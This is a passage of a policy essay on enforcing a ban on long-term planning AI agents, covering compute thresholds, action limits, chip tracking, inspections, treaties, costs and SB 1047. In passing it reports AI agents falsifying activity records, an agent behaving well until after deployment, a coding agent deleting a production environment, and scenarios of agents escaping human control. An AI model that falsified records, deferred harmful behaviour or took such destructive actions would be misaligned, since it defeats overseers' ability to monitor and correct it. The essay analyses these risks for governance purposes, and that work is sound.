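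Those estimates describe small changes, and Ord warns that many ways of using extra inference stop helping beyond some point. In early 2025, a GPT-4-level model might not have made good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. But OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and Ord expected developers to keep raising the limit. Extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time, so it is a greater concern for a ban on long-term planners than for a law about chatbots in general. Giving every customer 10,000 times more computation would be ruinously expensive, but someone who wanted one very good plan would only have to pay for it once.

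Adding training and inference compute together, as Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations does, would barely capture the change that Ord describes. Suppose a model has 10^11 parameters and took 10^24 operations to train. Running it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Using ten thousand times as much compute on the answer takes 2 × 10^18, or two millionths of the training compute. A regulator could not measure the difference in the total, even if the answer were as good as that of a model trained with hundreds of times more compute.

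Aguirre also proposes a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second, which by his figures is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit would restrict a very large, fast system, but the search in this example would take only a fiftieth of a second at that speed.

Osogami identifies four problems with setting a separate, much lower threshold for inference compute. First, researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the gain varies with the task and the model. Second, several operators can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, and the more copies search, the more likely one of them is to find a dangerous loophole. Third, it is often unclear where a single run begins and ends, because one agent can store results that another retrieves later. Fourth, an agent that keeps learning can use a lot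 of compute to search for a good sequence of steps, then train itself to produce the whole sequence at once, which lets it plan well afterward with very little inference compute.

Ord adds that a threshold for inference compute would regulate how people use a model, whereas existing thresholds identify dangerous models. He considers a two-tier rule that would cover any model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model above about 10^24 that has had further training to benefit from heavy inference. The second tier is closer to what an LTPA ban is meant to control, because that further training makes models better at working through long problems. It would also cover reasoning models that cost less than a million dollars to pre-train, and Ord accepts that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

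### What counts as training

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. In each round, its network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves, and then learned to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network guided a better search in the next round. A law that counted only the final training step would miss most of the computation that made the program strong.

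The EU AI Act's count of training compute includes all activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. In 2024, they found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute used in pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent. The one exception was a small robotics model, where fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as pre-training. They also thought it impractical to recount every time someone fine-tuned a model.

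Their recommendation suits a reporting duty but would be a serious mistake in a ban on long-term planners, because it would leave out the reinforcement learning that may teach a model to plan. The Act's broader count includes that training but stops at deployment, so it doesn't cover what an agent learns afterward.

The European rules are also lenient toward people who modify someone else's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Yet a little further training can bring out a lot of ability, as the puzzle experiments by Xu and colleagues showed. If Cohen's exemption for imitators came with a one-third rule, someone could retrain an exempt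 model to pursue a long-term goal without coming near the limit.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that with the rise of reasoning models, the European cutoff may miss the real source of a model's ability unless regulators stretch the meaning of "training" quite far. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none ties a duty to inference. He rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and concludes that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but that none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

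### Limiting actions instead of computation

Osogami would regulate how much an agent may do on its own, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. A developer or operator would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, a maximum number of consecutive actions before a person must step in, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The agent would count its own actions and shut down when it reached the limit. Given the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident, the operator should probably keep the count instead.

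An agent's actions are easier to observe than its planning ability. An operator can record each message the agent sends and each outside service it calls without knowing whether it chose them by search or out of habit. Osogami prefers this approach to earlier safety methods that judge an action by the state of the world at the time, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or say in advance which features would signal a catastrophe. His rule would also apply to the billing firm's agent, regardless of what its training rewarded.

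Actions are no easier to define than plans. Osogami suggests ignoring internal reasoning and counting only actions with tangible effects outside the agent. But an agent allowed to write and run code could put a year of scheduled messages into one script, which might count as a single action. He would answer that an agent is not ready for use if nobody can ensure that each action available to it is safe. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most programming agents. The law would also have to define human intervention, because an agent is still operating alone if an employee clicks "approve" every fifty actions without reading anything.

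Groups of agents are even harder to regulate. Osogami proposes treating the connected actions of several agents as one graph and limiting its size, but he has no solution for agents that come to cooperate by chance. With a limit of 100 actions each, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could have taken 120,000 actions in total, and a regulator who believed the agents were isolated would have had no reason to add these up.

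The rule also depends on evidence that Cohen would distrust, because regulators would extend an agent's limit if it had behaved well. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date after its deployment, in which case its good record would be a poor guide to its later behaviour. The limit would still reduce how much the agent could do before someone checked its work, but it would not stop a company from building the agent or a thief from running a copy without the counter. Osogami offers the rule as a baseline for further research and would keep training compute as one part of a wider system.

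### Large models that are not planners

The formula for training compute has no term for what the training rewards. A run with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations whether the model learns to predict text, generate video or increase a company's profits over ten years. Compute therefore can't replace the definition of an LTPA. At best it can show which LTPAs might be capable enough to worry about.

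European law already combines a compute threshold with a test of what a model can do. Under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land describes them, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A ban could similarly combine a compute threshold with a test of the training objective, which would exempt a huge model that only imitates people, as Cohen wants.

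But the second test excludes little if legislators interpret the definition broadly, since almost every commercial language model has had some RL. Whether a ban covers a model would then depend mostly on the compute threshold, which more models will exceed each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 77 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10^26 operations, the forecasts are 24 and 81. These are median estimates, and the 90 per cent range for the 165 is 103 to 306. The forecast includes models that are not planners, so it gives only an upper limit on how many models a ban would affect at each threshold.

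Legislators could set a lower compute threshold for agents trained on long-term rewards than for other systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did something similar, setting a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler say that such lower thresholds make sense only if risk rises reliably with compute in the field concerned and the threshold doesn't cover too many developers. They were unsure that the biological threshold met either condition. A threshold for agents trained on long-term rewards would need evidence that it meets both.

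### A first filter and a final decision

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy". More compute tends to produce more accurate predictions, which tend to bring greater ability, which tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. They defend compute as a first filter that separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly don't. Evaluations and risk assessments then determine what the developer has to do. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users in the same way. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses, but its size alone doesn't establish that it is harmful.

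Existing AI thresholds mostly work like this:

| Rule | Line in operations | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, with a test of what the model generates | Documentation, transparency and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | A presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain security |
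| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results |

A provider whose model exceeds the European training compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that exceeding the threshold creates a presumption only that the model is highly capable, and that the law separately requires a systemic risk.

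The first-filter defence works for duties like these because mistakes are easy to correct. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some extra testing and the regulator can later lift the requirements. Under a ban, the developer would lose the model or never get to build it. Heim and Koessler themselves say that cruder measures should go with less costly and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few rich companies exceed them, which might have covered Aguirre's cap when he proposed it. But Cohen's threshold can't be that high, because it has to be low enough that no model below it could escape human control.

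Aguirre favors a prohibition based on compute despite its drawbacks. He argues that a prohibition needs the most precise definition possible, and that operations are easier to count and audit than abilities. He also admits that a cap is a crude measure, would be unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level systems unless it were quite low, and might become irrelevant if algorithms improve. His cap applies whether or not a system plans, with no exemption for imitators, so it avoids the difficulties of defining an LTPA but forbids much more than LTPAs.

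Osogami concedes to the proposal's supporters that nobody yet has a better way to evaluate risks of human extinction than training compute. That is a good reason to include compute in a ban, but a large training run doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. A compute filter therefore needs a second stage, and the AI Act's second-stage tests would come too late for a law meant to prevent dangerous systems from being built.

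The second stage could instead examine the developer's plans. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. Under a ban, that notice could serve as an application for permission. The regulator would check what the training will reward and over what period, refuse runs that reward long-term results, and allow a text predictor of the same size. Compute would determine only who has to apply. This would catch a company that sets out to train a long-term planner, but not a customer who takes a permitted model, adds a search program and gives it a ten-year goal.

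## Enforcing the ban: chips, inspections and other countries

A permit system covers only the developers who apply for permits. To cover the rest, a government has to know who holds the chips, which clusters run large jobs and what each job trains a model to do, and it has to be able to stop illegal jobs. Finding out what a job trains is the weakest point, because an LTPA is a kind of algorithm and a count of chips shows only how much computation someone could do. A critic can therefore accept the definition and the threshold and still doubt that anyone could enforce the ban.

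Clark's one enforcement objection to the article itself was that research would move to a freer country. The rest of the evidence comes from people designing ways to enforce other rules, usually a cap on compute or a halt to work on superintelligence, so it applies to the LTPA ban only indirectly.

### Knowing who holds the chips

Chips are the easiest thing to control because so few companies make them. The UN policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. It lists the amount, location and allocation of computing power among the things that states can verify now or could verify soon. The production controls that Cohen and colleagues discuss could begin with a factory record of each chip and its buyer. Few private buyers would notice, because leading AI chips are too expensive to put in phones. Astral Codex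 Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one such chip, the Nvidia H100, at $40,000.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The researchers would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. They think old chips would still matter after new ones outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

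*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, recommends a US–China deal, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s (an invented figure), the other 1 per cent would be 100,000 chips. Running together at full speed, they could do 10^26 operations in under 12 days. But someone would first have to gather them in a building with an enormous power supply, which is hard to hide. Training across scattered chips is much less effective. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models.

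In 2026, the main controls in force are US limits on exporting advanced chips to China. No international register shows where the world's AI chips are. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute that don't depend on other countries' cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes adding location tracking to a chip's firmware as a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear test of success. It classes enforcing export controls and confirming that owners have scrapped old chips as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and need constant adjustment.

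### Finding the large jobs

A cloud company can report its customers' large jobs without reading their code, but when a company runs jobs on its own chips, there is no outside provider to report them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats confirming a declared amount of training compute and ruling out undeclared runs as separate tasks. Good records can settle a dispute over a declared amount, but a regulator has to account for what every large cluster was doing to rule out undeclared runs.

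Aguirre would build enforcement into the hardware. Under the example scheme in *Keep the Future Human*, developers would register any run above 10^25 operations. Chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would receive data about the chips' use, and later versions would report directly to an international agency as well as to the owner. Aguirre thinks software updates could add many of these features to existing chips, but that a robust system would need new hardware.

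Scher and colleagues rely more on inspectors. Their draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. It also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. The limit on cluster size therefore gives inspectors a long time to notice an illegally large run.

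That margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Barnett (2025) supports their case in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers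 and intelligence. They grant that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". An LTPA ban could allow research into efficiency, but the regulator would then have more and smaller clusters to search every year.

### Seeing what a job trains

An inspector who saw only how much compute a training run used could not tell a text predictor from a model trained to maximise profit over decades, because that total doesn't depend on what the training rewards. An inspector who could read the code and trace how it calculates reward would have a good chance of telling them apart.

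*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that require the inspected country to admit inspectors, and those that require agreements about hardware. A country working alone might find a data centre from satellite images or electricity use, but it couldn't read a reward function that way. Without a spy or an informant, it would need access to enforce an LTPA ban abroad. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even for simpler agreements, checking total operations or the split between training and inference would not be enough against a government developing AI in secret.

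The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer to what an LTPA ban needs. For training runs in the size range it allows but monitors, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. An LTPA law could approve text prediction on human writing and reinforcement learning on tasks that end within a day, and require special permission for anything else. Inspectors would then not need to recognise every possible long-term planner, but they would have to examine far larger runs than under the draft. The draft forbids all runs above 10^24 operations, so an inspector who finds a bigger one can stop it whatever its purpose. A ban with Cohen's exemption for imitators would allow such runs if their objectives were lawful, so inspectors would need to see the code and data behind the largest models in the world.

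Even reading the code might not be enough to tell whether a system is being trained to plan for the long term, because a training program often receives its reward as a number from another program. That number might record whether some software just passed a test, or it might be another model's forecast of profits in ten years. Rewards based on the forecast arrive immediately, but they still train the system to favour plans for the distant future. An inspector would have to trace the number to its source, and legislators would have to decide whether a forecast of long-term success counts as a long-term reward. MONA, the Google DeepMind method in which an overseer rates how promising each step is, raises the same question.

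The inspector also has to know that the code they are shown is the code that ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices called network taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a separate facility built to check it without exposing secrets.

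Auditors would need to check only a small random sample of records. If they examined one in 10,000, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing an unapproved job that had produced 50,000 records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, says that such a system could also check that a data centre runs only approved models and scaffolds. This would help with one of the hardest cases for the ban, in which a customer adds a search program to a permitted model and gives it a ten-year goal, because that combination would not be on a monitored data centre's approved list. However, somebody would have to review every scaffold that customers wanted to use, and businesses write a great many.

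None of this is ready for routine use. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved problems with splitting optical signals and manufacturing enough secure taps, and calls for demonstrations and pilot projects. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more hopeful forecast: within a few years, states could verify what happens in data centres if they developed new hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

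Within one country, much of this equipment may be unnecessary. A legislature can require a developer to keep its training code and reward records, admit inspectors and protect employees who report false records. A large company would find it difficult to train a model for long-term profit without dozens of engineers knowing. At home, then, the ban needs skilled inspectors with strong legal powers, which is expensive but possible. The objection is much more damaging abroad, where the inspectors might work for a rival. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan, which would require less detail about the largest permitted systems than an LTPA ban would.

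### Further training and open models

The training that turns a text predictor into a planner may need far less compute than the original run. Developers rarely publish the share they spend on reinforcement learning (RL). In 2024, Heim and Koessler found that the typical share for fine-tuning was 1 per cent, but that was before the large RL runs behind today's reasoning models, so the figure is probably too low now. Even a small share can improve a model considerably. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model of similar scale without reasoning training would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model.

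OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Further training with 1 per cent as much compute would take 5 × 10^22 operations, or about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s at half speed. Aguirre's accounting rules would count both, giving the resulting model a total of just over 5 × 10^24. They would also count the compute of a large model that produced training data for a smaller one. These rules prevent a developer from claiming that a powerful model is small, but they don't help a regulator find the 28-hour job, which monthly inspections would probably miss.

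Training on distant outcomes should be easier to notice than most fine-tuning, because it takes either a long time or a lot of simulation. If the reward is based on next year's real profits, the developer has to wait a year for it. In simulation, if a model with 10^11 parameters has to write 10 million tokens to get through one year of running a company, that year takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. Simulating 10,000 years would then take 2 × 10^22, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. This gives the regulator some chance of catching Cohen's central case, an agent whose reward depends on the long run. It doesn't help with a model that learns to plan on short tasks and gets its long-term goal from a customer.

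A regulator can most easily supervise the company that runs a model, but other people can run an openly released model without that company. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse to run or retrain it for a forbidden purpose. Once the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough chips can run or retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Cohen discussed open models in the Center for AI Policy interview, though in connection with California's SB 1047 rather than his own proposal. He thought that developers should not openly release a model that carried a substantial risk of critical harm, and that researchers should study such a model in a contained setting.

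His exemption for imitators makes this harder to apply, because a company could lawfully publish an extremely capable imitator and someone else could then retrain it to pursue a long-term goal. To prevent that, a regulator would have to restrict the release of models that the ban allows, or control the small clusters on which people could retrain them.

Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, because after that, controls would have to cover inference too and become more invasive. An LTPA ban would also be easier to enforce if legislators acted early. Controls on large clusters cover most of the problem while the strongest open models are still too weak to become dangerous planners, but much less of it once a little retraining would be enough.

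### Stopping a forbidden job

A government that finds a forbidden job on its own territory can obtain a court order, fine the company or have the cloud provider cut off the customer. Aguirre's governor would be faster, since the chips would stop when permission ran out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work whenever governments choose an "Off Switch". It doesn't exist yet, and the paper lists about 400 research questions across several scenarios, including which compute governments would need to monitor after a halt and how. Barnett and Scher describe their preferred plan as difficult to implement, incomplete as a strategy and slow to deliver AI's benefits.

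Stopping another country's project is much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow members to disrupt the project by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already deter one another in this way. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its efforts, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres.

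Sabotage is better suited to enforcing a ban on huge projects than a ban on a kind of algorithm. A rival country can see a large data centre, but it can't see whether the data centre is training an imitator or a long-term planner. It may therefore attack a lawful project by mistake, or wait for proof and act too late. Barnett and Scher doubt that a standoff based on the threat of sabotage would be stable unless countries could see one another's projects clearly.

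### Denying resources or signing treaties

If Cohen is right that safer designs are less capable, a country that required them would put its companies at a disadvantage to companies in countries that didn't. His two remedies are denying other countries the resources and signing treaties with them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and they concern reaching the current frontier rather than building an agent that could escape. They still lend some support to Clark's objection. A national ban could delay the first dangerous LTPA, but six months is very little time for the research that Cohen says must come before anyone relaxes the ban.

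Whether a treaty can stop the race depends on what governments believe about the danger. Suppose a government gives 3 points to both countries refraining from building LTPAs, 1 to both building them, and 0 to refraining alone. If it accepts Cohen's argument, it might give 2 to building alone, since its own agent could escape. Refraining is then better if it thinks the other country is more likely than not to refrain, and inspections can provide that confidence. A government that dismisses the argument might give 4 to building alone. Building is then better whatever the other country does, so inspections alone won't change its mind. It would refrain only if it expected building to bring a penalty, such as sanctions, worth more than one point.

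Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think voluntary pauses by companies can overcome the competition between states. By late 2026 the two governments had begun to talk about AI, and American developers had made voluntary safety commitments. But neither the talks nor the commitments limit what anyone may train, and neither gives foreign inspectors access to data centres.

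Export controls are further along, but they serve a different purpose. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), supports limiting China's supply of chips on the grounds that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. A country can pursue that aim while its own companies build the agents that Cohen wants to forbid. He suggested export controls as an interim measure against countries where reliable diplomacy seems unlikely. Used alone, they would slow those countries down but do nothing about LTPAs at home.

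Denying chips can also make a treaty harder to sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In his view, better verification can't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the capability thresholds or who inspects sites with military links.

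His criticism is about a treaty on general AI development, but it applies even more strongly to LTPAs. The parties to a compute cap can at least agree on what they are counting. Suppose a treaty forbids training on rewards more than 30 days ahead, and American inspectors find a Chinese logistics model that learned from 40-day simulations. China replies that the last ten days served only to check the results and never affected the reward. Even with complete records, engineers on each side might read the code differently, and somebody would have to settle the dispute. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so neither would have a majority if they disagreed.

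Arms-control bodies have procedures for such disputes, and an LTPA treaty could appoint a neutral technical panel. But both powers would have to accept its rulings on systems they might regard as vital to their economies or armed forces. They might find it easier to agree on a cruder rule, such as a cap on the size of all training runs, because there would be less to argue about. That rule would also prohibit imitators above the limit, and Cohen's ban is narrower than Aguirre's because it permits them.

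### What the proposal's own controls answer

Cohen's supporters can reply that these objections describe the proposal's requirements rather than faults in it. Bengio and colleagues already call for "stringent controls" on resources, so showing that a ban would fail without chip controls explains why the proposal includes them. Cohen proposes treaties and restrictions on resources because research could move abroad, so the same reply works against Clark.

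Controls on resources can lead an inspector to a large cluster, but they can't show what objective the cluster is being used for. Mandatory reporting, which the article also discusses, could fill that gap if developers had to report their training objectives and inspectors could compare the reports with the code and the records of what ran. A national law could require this now, and many of the records already exist. The network taps that would let rival countries make the same comparison are still being designed.

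Retraining open models is a more serious difficulty, because it needs only a few chips and the controls cover only large numbers of them. Supporters would have to add limits on the release of capable models, including imitators, or accept that the ban's reach will shrink as those models improve. Either choice would make the proposal less attractive to people who liked it for leaving most AI alone.

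An imperfect ban might still be worth having. The companies most likely to build the first dangerous long-term planning agent are large, need thousands of chips and have a lot to lose by breaking the law, so a regulator could probably deter them long before it could find every small violator. The value of deterring them depends on how soon a less cautious developer, at home or abroad, could build one with fewer chips.

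## Costs to innovation and the reach of state power

The companies that a ban would deter most easily also build many of the agents that businesses now use. *AI Agents* (Shamir, 2024) reported that most leading developers planned to release more agentic models within a year, and that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, envisioned a company with 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reported that by May 2026 people were widely using agents to produce software, conduct business and automate personal tasks.

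The economic objection is that a ban would outlaw the main product of a new industry. A firm that buys an agent to manage its supply chain is paying for its ability to plan well months ahead. President Trump made the general case for growth in September 2026, the same week that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Like most objections about cost and state power, this one concerns AI regulation in general and applies to the 2024 proposal only by extension.

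### What the economy would lose

Some measured gains from agents are large. IFP reports that, on an open-ended AI safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. That is one company's result on one problem, and the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work all fell short. IFP also says that, as of August, Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI progress, although developers were using AI for more and more of their research.

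An estimate of the benefits of agents also has to subtract the damage they do. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. None of these results measures how much a whole economy gains from agents, or how much of that gain depends on planning over a long horizon. A well-drafted ban could still allow a coding agent that finishes its job in an afternoon.

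A ban would lose the benefits of the most capable long-term planners, such as an agent that could run a drug company's research for five years. Legislators can't avoid this loss through better drafting, because the law's purpose is to stop such systems. A vague boundary would cause a further loss by leading companies to give up products that the law allows.

Suppose a company has a scheduling agent that would earn $10 million if it is lawful and cost $60 million in penalties and wasted work if it isn't. The company's lawyers see a 20 per cent chance that the regulator will treat it as a long-term planner. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, a loss of $4 million, so the company cancels a product that is probably legal. If the regulator had to give a binding answer in advance, four out of five such products would go ahead. Better drafting and quick rulings can therefore prevent many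 of these cancellations without allowing any dangerous systems.

### When a ban is worth its cost

A ban is worth its cost in a given year if D × L > B, where D is the amount by which the ban reduces that year's probability of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and B is the value of the benefits forgone. If B is $500 billion and L is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, then B/L is 0.005, and the ban has to reduce the probability by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the probability would otherwise be 1 per cent, for example, the ban has to bring it below 0.5 per cent.

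Over-inclusion increases the reduction in risk needed to justify a ban. Suppose only $200 billion of the $500 billion loss comes from dangerous planners, and the other $300 billion comes from harmless systems that the law forbids or discourages. A ban with a perfect boundary would need to reduce the risk by only 0.2 points. If a very loose boundary increased the loss from harmless systems to $1.3 trillion, the total would be $1.5 trillion and the ban would need to reduce the risk by 1.5 points. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year, the ban would fail this test even if it removed the risk completely.

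Weak enforcement matters just as much. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and two-fifths of it comes from developers the law can reach, the ban reduces the risk by at most 0.4 percentage points a year, which is not enough. Enforcement can also create dangers, such as a conflict after one country sabotages another's data centre, and a fair calculation would subtract the added risk from D.

The two sides put very different numbers into this formula. A loss of $100 trillion is a low figure for human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives $8,000 trillion, and a fall in risk of only about 0.006 percentage points would then justify a cost of $500 billion a year. Some critics think this makes the test worthless, since anyone can justify any cost by naming a large enough disaster. But critics who reject such figures still have to estimate what a smaller catastrophe would cost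 and how likely it is.

Estimates of the probability vary even more. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. An even chance of catastrophe over 20 years is about 3.4 per cent a year. At that level, with the original figures, a ban would pass the test if it removed about 15 per cent of the risk. IFP thinks the risks of automating AI research are plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. Someone who puts the yearly risk at one in 10,000 would reject the ban even if it removed all the risk.

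Cohen's argument doesn't settle which of them is right. He concludes that an agent meeting certain assumptions would probably take over, but he told the Center for AI Policy that the argument doesn't cover which agents people are likely to build. A legislator who finds it convincing still needs a separate estimate of how soon somebody would build such an agent if there were no ban.

The benefits are also uncertain because a five-year ban would delay many products rather than prevent them. The delay would matter little for an accounting program, but people would die waiting for a cancer drug. The same agent can bring both benefits and risks. Shamir gives the example of highly automated laboratories, where agents could speed up discovery but could also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

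### California's SB 1047

California had a smaller version of this argument in 2024 over SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to catastrophic harm. The bill would not have banned a kind of system, but it would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

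Cohen said the bill was really about catastrophes less severe than losing control of AI. His interviewer gave the examples of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cohen said Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had stirred up much of the opposition. Opponents called the risks speculative and said current language models could not cause such catastrophes.

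Cohen replied that if nobody causes the harm, nobody faces penalties, so investors would have little to fear from the bill unless their companies might cause it. But a company that is sure its model is harmless still has to pay for audits, and it may worry that a court will blame it for something a customer did. Cohen partly concedes this when he says his point holds only "to a first approximation", because a company might also face penalties for an imminent harm that never happened. His reply does answer critics who say both that the harm is impossible and that liability for it would ruin the industry.

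Cohen found the academic opposition more legitimate. Many researchers study open models and feared that developers would stop releasing them. He answered that developers would face minimal liability for models with no serious risk of critical harm, and that the bill would effectively remove only risky models from the market. He compared releasing a dangerous model for study to releasing pathogens into the wild so that scientists can study them.

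The comparison is fair for a model that everyone agrees is dangerous. For borderline models, the developer has to judge the risk and would bear the consequences of a mistake, while outside researchers get most of the benefit of a release. A cautious company might keep a harmless model closed for the same reason the company in the earlier example cancelled its scheduling agent. Researchers would also need the developer's permission to study a model in a contained setting, which the developer might withhold if the research could embarrass it.

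Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, amid what Shamir calls fierce opposition from Big Tech and Silicon Valley venture capitalists. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. An LTPA ban would answer part of that objection because it would regulate models based on what they are trained to pursue. But SB 1047 failed even though it would have let nearly every company keep building what it wanted, so a law that forbids the industry's most ambitious products would be harder to pass.

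The politics has changed since then, at least inside the companies. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

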